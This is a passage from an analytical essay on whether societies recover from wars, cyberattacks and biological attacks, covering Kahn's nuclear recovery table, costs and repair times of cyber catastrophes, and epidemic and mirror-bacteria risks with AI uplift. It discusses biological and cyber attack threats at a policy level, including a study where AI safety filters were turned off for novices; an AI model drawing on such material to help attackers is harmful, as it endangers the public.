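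National economies have recovered less well than Japan's cities. Using data on 60 countries over 150 years, Federle, Meier and colleagues found in *The Price of War* (2026) that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10 percent where the fighting takes place. Countries that trade heavily with the war zone suffer too. In *Recovery from economic disasters* (2024), Ćorić and Škrabić Perić studied extreme economic crises over two centuries, whatever their cause. The average loss of output exceeded 26 percent within the first few years and was very persistent.

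Output can also recover before other things do, because rebuilding bridges adds to output even while the country still has few of them. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development makes this point in its *Transition Report 2022-23*. Five years after a war, a country's stock of buildings, machines and roads is still on average 12 percent smaller than that of similar countries that stayed at peace. Even after 25 years, its population is often significantly smaller because of deaths, emigration and low birth rates. *The Aftermath of Civil War* gives a somewhat more hopeful picture of countries where the end of the fighting begins a lasting peace, since they can then recover gradually. Lasting peace may be hard to achieve if the attackers are still at large.

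### Kahn's table and its critics

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, thought that a country could recover from far greater losses. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* has a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which pairs two million dead with one year of economic recuperation, 20 million with ten years and 160 million with a hundred years.

Kahn wanted leaders to see the difference between these outcomes, because a leader who thinks every nuclear war is equally final has no reason to limit one. But from the first row to the last, deaths rise eightyfold and the recovery time rises a hundredfold, so the two are almost proportional. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, and on Kahn's figures its economy would eventually recover even if nearly nine in ten of them died. No row describes a country that never recovers, so the table has no ruin threshold.

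Kahn cited the Soviet Union as a precedent. Wohlstetter (2010) recounts in *Herman Kahn* that German forces occupied an area with 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry, and that the country lost a third of its wealth yet rebuilt in six years. The Soviets had still kept the other 60 percent, their government never stopped working, and their allies sent food and trucks throughout the war. Kahn saw that size might matter in a way his table doesn't reflect. He wrote that nobody doubts the nation will continue in some form after an attack with kiloton bombs, but that multi-megaton weapons put this in question even in a short war.

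*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) gave no recovery time for an all-out attack. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agency that wrote it to advise the US Congress, concluded that nobody knew how to estimate the likelihood that industrial civilization would collapse in the areas attacked. The damage from smaller attacks was easier to bound. Ten Soviet missiles aimed at oil refineries would destroy 64 percent of American refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. OTA thought the economy could recover from this, though the damage would be immense.

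For a larger attack, OTA expected conditions to get worse before they got better. Survivors would at first live off prewar stocks of food, fuel and spare parts. Before those stocks ran out, they would have to reach viability, the point at which production at least covers what people consume and what wears out.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a race can go. Suppose the survivors need 100 units of goods a month, including replacements for worn-out machines. They produce 40 in the first month and raise this by 5 each month, so they reach 100 in the thirteenth month. By then they have drawn 60 + 55 + 50 + … + 5 = 390 units from their stocks. A starting stock of 400 units would last long enough, but a stock of 300 would run out in the seventh month, when production is only 70. Workers would then go hungry, machines would stop for lack of parts and production might start to fall.

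The 390 units are the gap between need and supply added up over time, the same kind of area that Bruneau and colleagues measure. If stocks can't cover the gap, the recovery assumed in the formula may never happen. Two countries can therefore suffer the same damage, yet one recovers and the other doesn't because its stocks were smaller. Kahn's table measures damage only in deaths, so both countries would look the same in it.

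OTA also warned against adding up the surviving people and machines and treating the total as a nation. An intact tractor factory is no use if the only plant that makes its tires is gone. Surviving equipment might need materials and skills that no longer exist, and people would have lost confidence that the country could protect them.

Hill (1987) reviewed research on economic recovery after disasters in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. He found that most researchers had studied physical infrastructure, which is everything tangible that goes into production, rather than institutional infrastructure, which is the money, law, taxes and other arrangements that let people trade. They had documented how much physical infrastructure an attack could destroy, listed the obstacles to rebuilding it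 and worked out in general terms the conditions for recovery. They had done very little analysis of institutions, and much of what they had written about repairing the monetary and tax systems was speculation.

Hill also noted that most of the studies covered only the American domestic economy and left out international trade. He thought this was a serious gap, because many economies might escape direct damage and could supply what the United States lacked. He excluded the biological and weather effects of nuclear war from his review, so it doesn't address the possibility that soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests in those countries too.

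He used West Germany's reconstruction after 1945 as a historical parallel, while acknowledging that no past case perfectly matched nuclear attack. The economist Cochrane and the sociologist Mileti (1986) doubted the parallel in *The Consequences of Nuclear War*, arguing that the conditions behind the rapid German and Japanese recoveries were unlikely to recur.

They object that many recovery studies use input-output models, in which fixed coefficients state how much steel, fuel and labor each industry needs per unit of output. Statisticians compute these coefficients while the economy is in balance, but after a disaster firms would use more labor where machines were missing, and consumers would switch to whatever was available. Cochrane had simulated an economy that could make such substitutions, yet under certain conditions it never regained its prewar prominence.

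Cochrane and Mileti also worried about the loss of financial records. Monetary reform and clear property rights had helped countries recover quickly from past wars, and both depend on records of who owned and owed what. The Federal Reserve kept a bombproof backup of its computers, but few of the banks that supplied its data had one, so its computers might survive an attack but have little data to process. In November 1985, a computer failure at the Bank of New York left the bank $30 billion overdrawn, and the Federal Reserve had to lend it an unprecedented $22.6 billion, even though nothing was wrong at the Federal Reserve itself.

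None of this proves Kahn wrong, because his claim has never been tested. But the critics have the stronger argument about what the evidence covers. In every well-documented fast recovery, there was a working economy outside the damaged area. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan, while Japan and West Germany had the United States, which sent food and money and kept its markets open. Countries can recover from very large losses if institutions survive or outsiders help rebuild them. Extending this to a war that damages all the likely helpers is a guess, and a less certain one with each row of Kahn's table.

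### When people recover and the balance does not

Even a complete economic recovery would not show that a plural order had survived. By 1965 Japan's bombed cities had regained their old places among the country's cities and its economy was growing very fast, but Japan had lost its empire and relied on the United States for its defense. Western Europe's output passed its prewar level within a few years of the war, yet the half-dozen great powers that dominated the continent in 1939 did not come back as equals of the United States and the Soviet Union. The world as a whole was still plural, but it had fewer great powers.

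Balance depends on the relative strength of the powers, so it can be lost even as each of them recovers. Suppose two states each have an economy of 100 and spend the same share of it on their forces. The offense-defense balance is 2, so neither can conquer the other unless its economy is more than twice as large. A war cuts one economy to 50 and the other to 40. The first then grows by 5 percent a year and the second by 3 percent. After 35 years they stand at about 276 and 113. Both have recovered in output, since each economy is larger than before the war. But the first is now nearly two and a half times as large as the second, so the first state can conquer the other.

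The order in which losses are recovered also matters. Survivors might get a few warheads or an armored division working long before they rebuild treaties, reliable chains of command or trust in each other's promises. Whoever rearms first faces neighbors that cannot yet resist. A power that might have been content with its share before the war could decide to destroy the others, if only because it fears that one of them will do the same.

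A plural order can form again even after a single power has won, because empires break up. The Mongol empire split into rival states within about a century, and nobody reunited the territory of the western Roman empire after it fell. But distance and slow messages had made those empires hard to hold, whereas a modern conqueror would have aircraft, instant communications and perhaps a monopoly of nuclear weapons. Even if a plural order returned centuries later, that would not make good the loss to the powers that had disappeared, or to anyone who had hoped to live in them.

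The loss-area measure can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. A disaster that cut every power's output by a third for ten years would do enormous damage but might leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. An attack that disabled one power's armed forces for a month would barely reduce world output, but if a rival invaded during that month, the loss could be permanent.

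## Cyberattacks: the damage done and the speed of repair

Scholars of cyber conflict tend to think attackers have the advantage, though they have reached no consensus, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. If attackers do have the advantage, cyber conflict is a good test of whether quick repair can make offense dominance tolerable. Johansmeyer (2023), in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, argues that damage from a cyberattack is faster and cheaper to undo than damage from a missile. He calls this property reversibility and concludes that governments should rely less on deterrence and put more effort into recovery.

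### How people undo the damage

Most cyberattacks damage information, and a good copy is as useful as the original. A company with one clean copy of its programs can load it onto 10,000 computers, but if it lost 10,000 trucks, it would have to buy new ones.

Suppose ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays for the key, spreads through a hospital's network. Technicians first disconnect the computers so the malware can't reinfect the ones they repair. Then they find out how and when the attackers got in. If it was three weeks ago, every backup since then may contain the attackers' tools. Next they wipe the computers and reinstall the operating system and programs from clean copies. They patch the flaw that let the attackers in and change every password. Finally, they restore the patient records from the last backup they trust and reconnect the hospital's systems, starting with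 the one that checks who may log in, because the others depend on it.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The attackers may have deleted the backups, or the software's maker may have no patch. Records from after the last clean backup are gone unless somebody kept them on paper. The method also assumes working hardware and enough technicians who can get to it. If diagnosis takes d days, n computers each need h hours of work, and the technicians can put in w hours a day between them, the repair takes about

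d + (n × h)/w days.

If diagnosis takes 4 days and technicians work a total of 300 hours a day, repairing a hospital's 6,000 computers at half an hour each takes 4 + 3,000/300 = 14 days. If the same attack does the same damage to each of twenty more hospitals of that size, and all of them share those technicians, the last hospital is not repaired until day 4 + 63,000/300 = 214.

Backups cannot undo the theft of data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees, said that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The agency still had its own copies, but it could not recover the stolen ones, and the people affected could not change their fingerprints.

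Defenders can also limit the damage in advance. Lohn mentions secure backups, manual ways of running equipment, and paper ballots. A hacker who takes over the counting machines can delay an election result, but officials can still count the paper ballots. These safeguards need upkeep, and Lohn warns that as AI systems take over more work, workers may forget how to use manual controls and engineers may leave them out. For example, a driverless car without a steering wheel is hard to move after an attack.

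### What past attacks have cost

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) assembled what he describes as the first dataset of economic losses from cyber catastrophes. It covers 24 events since 1998 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. His summary puts the total at about $378 billion, but his figures for the individual events add up to about $356 billion. The two largest losses came from email worms, SoBig in 2003 (about $73 billion) and MyDoom in 2004 (slightly less).

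On these figures, losses have fallen steeply. The 14 events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 percent of the $356 billion, and the seven since 2009 for about 7 percent. Even in 2003, the worst year, cyber catastrophes cost a little over $130 billion, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024. Four of the cyber events came within 16 months in 2023 and 2024. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer takes this as a sign that cyber catastrophes may be growing more frequent but smaller. He puts the combined cost of those four at $5.7 billion in one place and $8–10 billion in another.

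The evidence behind the list is weak, as he admits. He collected 93 estimates from 20 public sources, many of them popular articles that rank the worst computer viruses and probably copy from one another. Ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he found only a range from $250 million to "several billion", and chose $1 billion. One of the estimates he considered for NotPetya, the most damaging malware of 2017, came from his own offhand remark at an insurance workshop.

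Much of the total depends on Mi2g, a security firm that published estimates about twenty years ago without explaining its method. Johansmeyer used Mi2g's figures where sources disagreed about SoBig, MyDoom and a worm called Klez, which together make up more than half of the total. Other experts accused the firm of spreading fear. He suggests that this criticism may be the best sign of its credibility, but his reasoning is hard to follow. If Mi2g did exaggerate, past cyberattacks did even less damage than he says, which helps his main argument, but the decline since 2004 was also less steep.

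Two researchers at RAND estimated that NotPetya cost between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer discarded both ends of that range as outliers and used the White House's figure of $10 billion, or $13 billion in 2025 dollars. He had some reason to distrust so wide a range, but the choice affects his ranking. At $57 billion, or about $74 billion in 2025 dollars, NotPetya would be the costliest event on the list, although about 70 percent of the losses would still date from 1998 to 2004. Estimates of such losses often differ. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling estimates that WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, cost about $8 billion, twice the figure Johansmeyer uses before adjusting for inflation.

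He also excludes attacks on single victims, so the list omits the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax, which cost about $1 billion. It does include the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, although a faulty software update caused it, not an attack. A list of economic losses also includes little of what a country loses when spies copy its weapon designs.

Johansmeyer works in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, and used to run a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates disaster losses. He therefore has experience with such estimates and access to people with private figures. After talking to insurers about the 2023 MOVEit data theft, he replaced published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion with $1 billion. His background also gives him an incentive to favor low estimates, because insurers can sell more cyber cover if the worst losses look bearable, and he favors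 leaving much of this risk to them rather than to governments. Security companies have the opposite incentive, because they can sell more products when customers fear attacks.

Even if every figure were three times too low, 27 years of cyber catastrophes would have cost only about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of what the world produces in one year. But past losses are a poor guide to how much damage the worst attack could do, and 24 cyber events are an even smaller sample than the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used. The costs are also weak evidence of how repair went, and individual cases are better evidence for that.

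### How long repairs have taken

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but, as Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, it offered no means of recovery, even to victims who paid. It first hit Ukrainian businesses in June 2017 and spread to at least 65 countries. One victim was Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) describes Maersk's recovery.

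Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that held a map of the network and controlled who could log in. Each was supposed to back up the others, but the malware wiped them at the same time. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Employees carried the copy to Britain by plane, and the company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Some staff worked for nearly two months to restore the rest of the software. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

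Maersk's recovery supports the view that damage from cyberattacks can be reversed. The company lost almost its entire network, but it was moving containers again within days and stayed in business. Its chairman said that volume fell by only 20 percent because employees did so much by hand. But the ten-day recovery depended partly on luck, because a power cut in Ghana had preserved a copy of the map of Maersk's network. Without it, the company would have had to reconstruct the map from scratch, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

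The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 was much shorter. According to *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), a Russian cyberattack cut off 230,000 people for between one and six hours. The electricity companies sent workers to the substations to switch the power back on by hand. More than two months later, the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired that the control centers were still not fully working. The companies could restore power long before they restored their computers because the equipment could run without them.

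Even if everyone affected had been without power for the full six hours, the loss would have been about 1.4 million person-hours. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, which was an accident, left some 50 million people without power for about 29 hours, a loss of 1.45 billion person-hours. By this measure, which is the same kind of loss area that earthquake engineers use, the accident was about a thousand times larger.

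Attackers can also try to hinder repair. In April 2022 Russia tried to black out about 2 million Ukrainians with malware that included a feature to slow restoration. The attempt failed, so it didn't show how well that feature would have worked. Johansmeyer doubts that such an outage would have lasted a week. In November of that year Russian missiles and bombs left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. These two cases are probably the best available comparison of cyber and physical attacks, because the attacker, the victim and the type of target were the same.

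Johansmeyer compares attacks on two energy companies in different countries. On May 7, 2021, the ransomware gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. The pipeline was running again in five days, after panic buying and local shortages. On March 3, 2022, a missile hit the Syvash wind farm in southern Ukraine. The wind farm was still shut nine months later, and its supplier expected parts shortages to slow any repair.

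Johansmeyer acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but it is weaker than he suggests. The ransomware had encrypted Colonial's office systems, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, so it took five days to restart undamaged equipment. Russian forces had occupied the wind farm. If Russia had disabled the turbines with malware before occupying the site, Ukrainian technicians still could not have reinstalled the software. The gap between five days and nine months therefore reflects the occupation as well as the difference between malware and missiles.

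He also thinks that the ransom, initially $5 million, made recovery easier, because DarkSide had a financial reason to help undo the damage. A hostile government would have no such reason. He may overstate the gang's help, since Bloomberg reported at the time that DarkSide's decryption tool was so slow that Colonial kept working from its own backups. If so, the case is better evidence that backups help recovery than that paying a ransom does.

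### The case for a higher ceiling

The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published two much worse scenarios, both developed with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the first, from 2015, a cyberattack on the grid of the northeastern United States leaves 93 million people without power and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years.

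Johansmeyer replies that nothing on this scale has ever happened. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, and he questions why fewer than twice as many people would lose more than 24 times as much. But he leaves out how long the power stays off. The 2003 blackout cost at most about $165 per person per day. At that rate, 93 million people would lose $243 billion in 16 days. Lloyd's assumed that the attack would damage generators and leave some areas without power for weeks, so its lower figure is more plausible than his comparison suggests. A loss of $1 trillion would take over two months at the same rate, though the daily cost would probably rise as hospitals ran out of diesel and shops ran out of food.

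The dispute is therefore mostly about repair time. Eling's research also points to repair time. He and two colleagues calculated the losses to the US economy in six extreme scenarios, including the failure of a cloud provider, an attack on hospitals and a coordinated attack on several industries. Their model starts from the share of output each industry loses, follows the effects on its customers and suppliers, and lets every industry recover at a set rate.

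An example with a single industry shows why that rate matters so much. Suppose an attack cuts the industry's output by 40 percent and the gap then shrinks by a tenth each day. The total loss is 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 + …, or 0.4/0.1 = 4 days of normal output. If the gap shrinks by only a hundredth each day, the loss is 0.4/0.01 = 40 days. In the real calculation, the estimate for hospitals ranges from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, mainly because nobody knows how fast they would recover.

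Eling notes that even his largest figure is only 0.3 percent of US output and less than half of the roughly $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. His results are much closer to Johansmeyer's figures than to those from Lloyd's. But because the researchers choose the recovery rate, the model cannot reveal a case in which recovery fails.

Destroyed hardware is the most likely reason for slow recovery. Software can damage the machines it controls, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian nuclear site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that attackers could ruin the large transformers that power grids depend on, some of which take years to replace. When replacements are slow to arrive, the number of machines that fail together matters as much as the damage to each. Suppose a country has 20 spare transformers and can obtain 5 new ones a month. If it loses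 15, it can replace them all from storage, but if it loses 80, replacing them all takes a year.

A cyberattack that burned out equipment across a continent would be much harder to distinguish from a storm. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, Johansmeyer (2025) thinks cyber losses have a natural limit because the damage is easier to reverse than that of a disaster like Hurricane Ida, which left crews tens of thousands of places to repair in 2021, many of them hard to reach. After such an attack, crews would have a similar list of repairs and would also have to clean the computers. Officials attributed more than 80 deaths to Ida and its aftermath, some of them to heat, so a long blackout would also do damage that no one could reverse. Johansmeyer is right, though, that a frightening scenario is easier to write than to carry out, and physical damage from cyberattacks has so far been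 rare.

Slow patching is a more ordinary problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that software in power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades. The operators may be unable to stop the plant, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or another program may work only with the old version. A web browser, by contrast, updates itself every few weeks. They conclude that attackers have a large advantage against infrastructure, since they need only one missed flaw.

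Slow patching affects recovery as well as how easily attackers get in. A water company that restores its control system from a clean backup also restores the old flaw. Unless the company can patch the flaw or disconnect the system, the same attacker can return the following week. Running the pumps by hand may keep water flowing in the meantime, if the company still has enough people who know how.

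Attackers can also reach many organizations at once because so many depend on the same code or supplier. Lohn distinguishes between a weakness that developers repeat in many separate products and a weakness in one central component on which many others depend. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a failure of the second kind. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike published a fix the same day, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and airlines were still canceling flights several days later. An attacker who caused such an outage would not publish a fix and might damage the backups first.

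No one has yet seen how the most capable states would use cyberattacks in a full-scale war with each other. Lohn cautions that the record of mild, reversible attacks comes from a period of relative peace between the main cyber powers. According to US intelligence agencies, Chinese hackers have broken into American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. The strongest counterevidence is again Ukraine, where cyberattacks played only a modest part even though Russia was fighting a major war.

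These arguments make it plausible that the worst cyberattack could do more damage than Johansmeyer's $73 billion, perhaps ten times as much or more. That is still far below the level at which several powers would cease to exist. Even the $3.5 trillion in the second Lloyd's scenario, spread over five years, is well under 1 percent of world output, while Bostrom's threshold is a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. A cyberattack could do worse only by setting off another kind of damage, for example by interfering with nuclear command or by weakening a country, either just before an invasion or through years of constant attacks.

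### What AI changes

Withers attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Ukraine partly to a shortage of labor. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so a government cannot easily have dozens ready when an invasion begins. In September 2025, he thought that AI systems able to conduct an attack from start to finish could remove this limit, though systems at the time were only beginning to be able to do this.

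A year later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step. If this is right, the limit is already weakening. But this is a company's account of its own model, and the ability to break in is not a measure of how long the victims would need to recover.

AI is more likely to raise the frequency of attacks than the damage from each one. If it makes skilled work easier to obtain, more groups can attack more often, including terrorists, who Lohn notes have so far lacked the skill to do much damage. But the use of AI in an attack doesn't make a wiped server harder to restore or increase the time needed to build a new transformer.

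More frequent attacks can still raise the worst-case damage over a year, because repairs start to overlap. If a country's hospitals suffer 4 successful attacks a month and each takes half a month to repair, on average 4 × 0.5 = 2 hospitals are out of action at any time. At 200 attacks a month, the average is 100. But if technicians can repair only 150 hospitals a month, the number out of action grows by 50 every month until the attacks slow down or the country finds more technicians. AI could raise the worst-case damage from a single campaign in the same way, by letting one attacker hit hundreds of organizations instead of a handful in the same week.

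Defenders can use AI too. Lohn expects that, if expert-level AI becomes widely available, small organizations could protect themselves about as well as the best-defended large companies do now, and that AI could find and fix flaws across huge amounts of old code. It could also speed up diagnosis after an attack. Withers is less hopeful because the most capable systems are expensive to run, and a defender has to pay for them across its whole network while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

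The balance probably differs by target. A software company that can update its products every day could gain more than its attackers, since an AI system that finds a flaw can also help write the patch. A power company gains much less from a patch that it cannot install until the plant's next maintenance shutdown, and a patch does not help it replace a burned-out transformer.

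## Biological weapons: high ceilings and many possible attackers

A biological attack spreads disease with bacteria, viruses or poisons from living things. The deaths are permanent, and a contagious disease keeps spreading without the attacker's help, so biology looks like the clearest case of a domain where a world of many powers cannot last if offense dominates. But past epidemics have rarely destroyed states, and very few people have tried to start one.

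### Growth and the cost of delay

Suppose doctors notice a new disease when it has N cases, the number of cases doubles every T days, and the government takes d days to impose measures that stop the growth. By then the number of cases is

N × 2^(d/T).

If an outbreak has 100 cases and doubles every four days, a government that waits two weeks to respond faces about 1,100 cases. After four weeks it faces 12,800, and after eight weeks about 1.6 million. By contrast, if repairs to a hospital hit by a cyberattack are delayed by a month, the hospital loses roughly a month of work.

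The formula overestimates cases in the later stages of an epidemic, because people become immune or stay at home. But it shows how much a defender gains by slowing a disease down, even without a cure. If masks and better ventilation stretch the doubling time from four days to eight, the eight-week delay leads to 12,800 cases instead of 1.6 million.

Only attacks with contagious agents grow in this way. People poisoned by a toxin such as ricin can't pass it on. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but hardly ever spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, and the outbreak ended there. The damage from such agents depends on how many people the attacker can reach directly, and doctors can often treat those who were exposed. Even so, OTA, the US Congress's technology agency, estimated in 1993 that a single attack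 on a large city could kill up to 3 million people in the worst case. That is comparable to the toll of a nuclear weapon, but the rest of the country would survive and could send help.

### What epidemics have done to states

According to the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*, 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than expected from earlier trends. Governments had reported only 7.0 million deaths from Covid-19. The rest were unrecorded Covid deaths and deaths from indirect causes, such as hospitals too full to treat other patients. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, although vaccines were already in use. In 2023, global life expectancy was still slightly below its 2019 level, though women's had fully recovered.

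The excess deaths come to about 0.3 percent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million of some 1.8 billion people, or roughly 1 to 6 percent. Neither disease brought down a government. Europe's kingdoms survived even the Black Death, which killed a third or more of the continent's people within a few years, and England and France were soon at war with each other again. On this evidence, a world of many powers can survive a loss twice as large as the 15 percent that Bostrom calls civilizational devastation.

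Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the ruler along with many of the defenders. Hernán Cortés and his local allies took the city the following year, ending the empire. Many of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught smallpox as children. The disease alone might not have ended the empire, but it weakened one side while an enemy was ready to attack. Epidemics in Europe had mostly struck all the kingdoms at about the same time, which may be why the balance of power between them survived.

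A modern state may also be easier to break than a medieval one. Most people in the fourteenth century lived close to the fields that fed them, whereas a city today depends on truck drivers, power engineers and water plant staff. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics, argues that societies would collapse if these people could not or would not go to work. Covid-19 did not test this argument, because it killed about 1 percent or fewer of the people it infected, and most essential workers kept working. Smallpox killed about 30 percent. If a disease like that made drivers stay at home, many more people could die of hunger and bad water than of the infection.

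The historical record suggests that states can survive epidemics that kill a few percent of their people. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could survive a deadlier disease in an economy that depends on supermarkets and power grids. Epidemic death tolls are also heavy-tailed, so a future epidemic could kill more people than any so far.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which don't exist, have the highest ceiling on worst-case damage that anyone has proposed in biology. Many of the molecules of life could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

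In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create a mirror organism, published a warning against doing so. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems recognize intruders largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells cut up an intruder's proteins to prepare pieces for inspection. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might multiply instead. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them.

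The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They also think treatment would not be enough. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could distribute them through every forest and ocean, and the bacteria would evolve as they spread. Hiroshima recovered with help from the rest of Japan, but mirror bacteria might leave no unharmed region to provide help.

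Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the warning. Mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* adds that mammals are not completely defenseless. Some ordinary bacteria have a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies. But T cells, which normally strengthen an immune reaction, probably would not support this response, so it might be too weak to rely on. *Microbial Primer* suggests studying the danger indirectly, for example by testing how well ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients.

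Later writers have mostly accepted the warning, but they distinguish mirror organisms from single mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risk from the molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. BBC Science Focus dates the UN board's conclusions to March 2026 and quotes the board as saying that the ability to develop mirror life is growing.

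In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. It therefore doesn't add to the worst damage a biological attack could do today, and for now only a few well-funded laboratories could afford to try making one. Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments not permit work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not fund it, while research on useful mirror molecules continues. Building safeguards into the bacteria would offer little protection, because others could copy the method and leave the safeguards out. A ban would become harder to enforce as the work gets cheaper, and Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI model might discover how to create mirror life much sooner.

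### Who would want to start an epidemic

For diseases closer to known ones, the argument for offense dominance rests on speed and on the number of possible attackers. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organize the defense. A response must therefore be extremely fast to prevent most of the damage, and it rarely is. The Covid-19 deaths of 2021 support this point, since governments already had vaccines but had not yet delivered them to most of the world.

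He thinks the main protection so far has been that the people able to cause an epidemic seldom want to. Those with the necessary training usually have a career, a disciplined character and much to lose, and people who want to kill strangers at random rarely have that training. This protection would weaken if an AI system could guide an untrained person through the work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the necessary skill and that one in a million of them would try in any given year. That makes 0.03 attempts a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI assistance raises the number of capable people to 3 million and the same fraction would try, there are three attempts a year. The rate would be higher still if the newcomers included a larger share of people with a grudge.

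Esvelt sorts possible attackers by what they want. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than 10 rogue states, all of which other countries can deter by threatening to retaliate. He also counts more than a thousand extremists, who want to coerce others, and more than a thousand "zealots", who want mass death and don't fear punishment. The last two numbers are little more than guesses. Like Hendrycks, Esvelt thinks powerful states have little use for contagious weapons, which take effect slowly and kill indiscriminately.

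Biberman (2025) writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that experts long considered biological weapons unpredictable and more likely to harm their users than their targets. Governments have mostly behaved as if they agreed. President Nixon cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" when he renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a large program, so a government may develop a weapon it has little reason to use.

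Biberman argues that genetic engineering is removing the old drawbacks of biological weapons. She calls the resulting weapons offense-dominant because they could take countless forms, and because victims might not notice an attack at first and might never learn who was behind it. These are good reasons to doubt that a threat of retaliation would deter an attack, but they don't show that attacking is cheaper than defending.

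Small groups have found biological weapons difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a graduate-trained virologist when it began a biological program in 1990. Its attempts failed, and in 1995 it killed 14 people in Tokyo with the nerve gas sarin, a chemical weapon. Esvelt argues that biology has become much easier since then, but he also wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic.

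Amodei thinks the best objection is one he rarely hears, that violent people may not want to use biological weapons. Such a weapon could infect them, takes months of patience, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many of them have. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because the hijackers of September 11, 2001 were patient and it would take only one person with the wrong motive. He thinks an attack probably won't come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

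### How much AI helps a beginner

Amodei's worry depends on AI systems being able to turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. AI models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure practical skills such as keeping cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without a teacher on five tasks that stood in for making a virus. The experiment ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

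The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Forecasters and subject experts had expected 27 percent and 12 percent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands.

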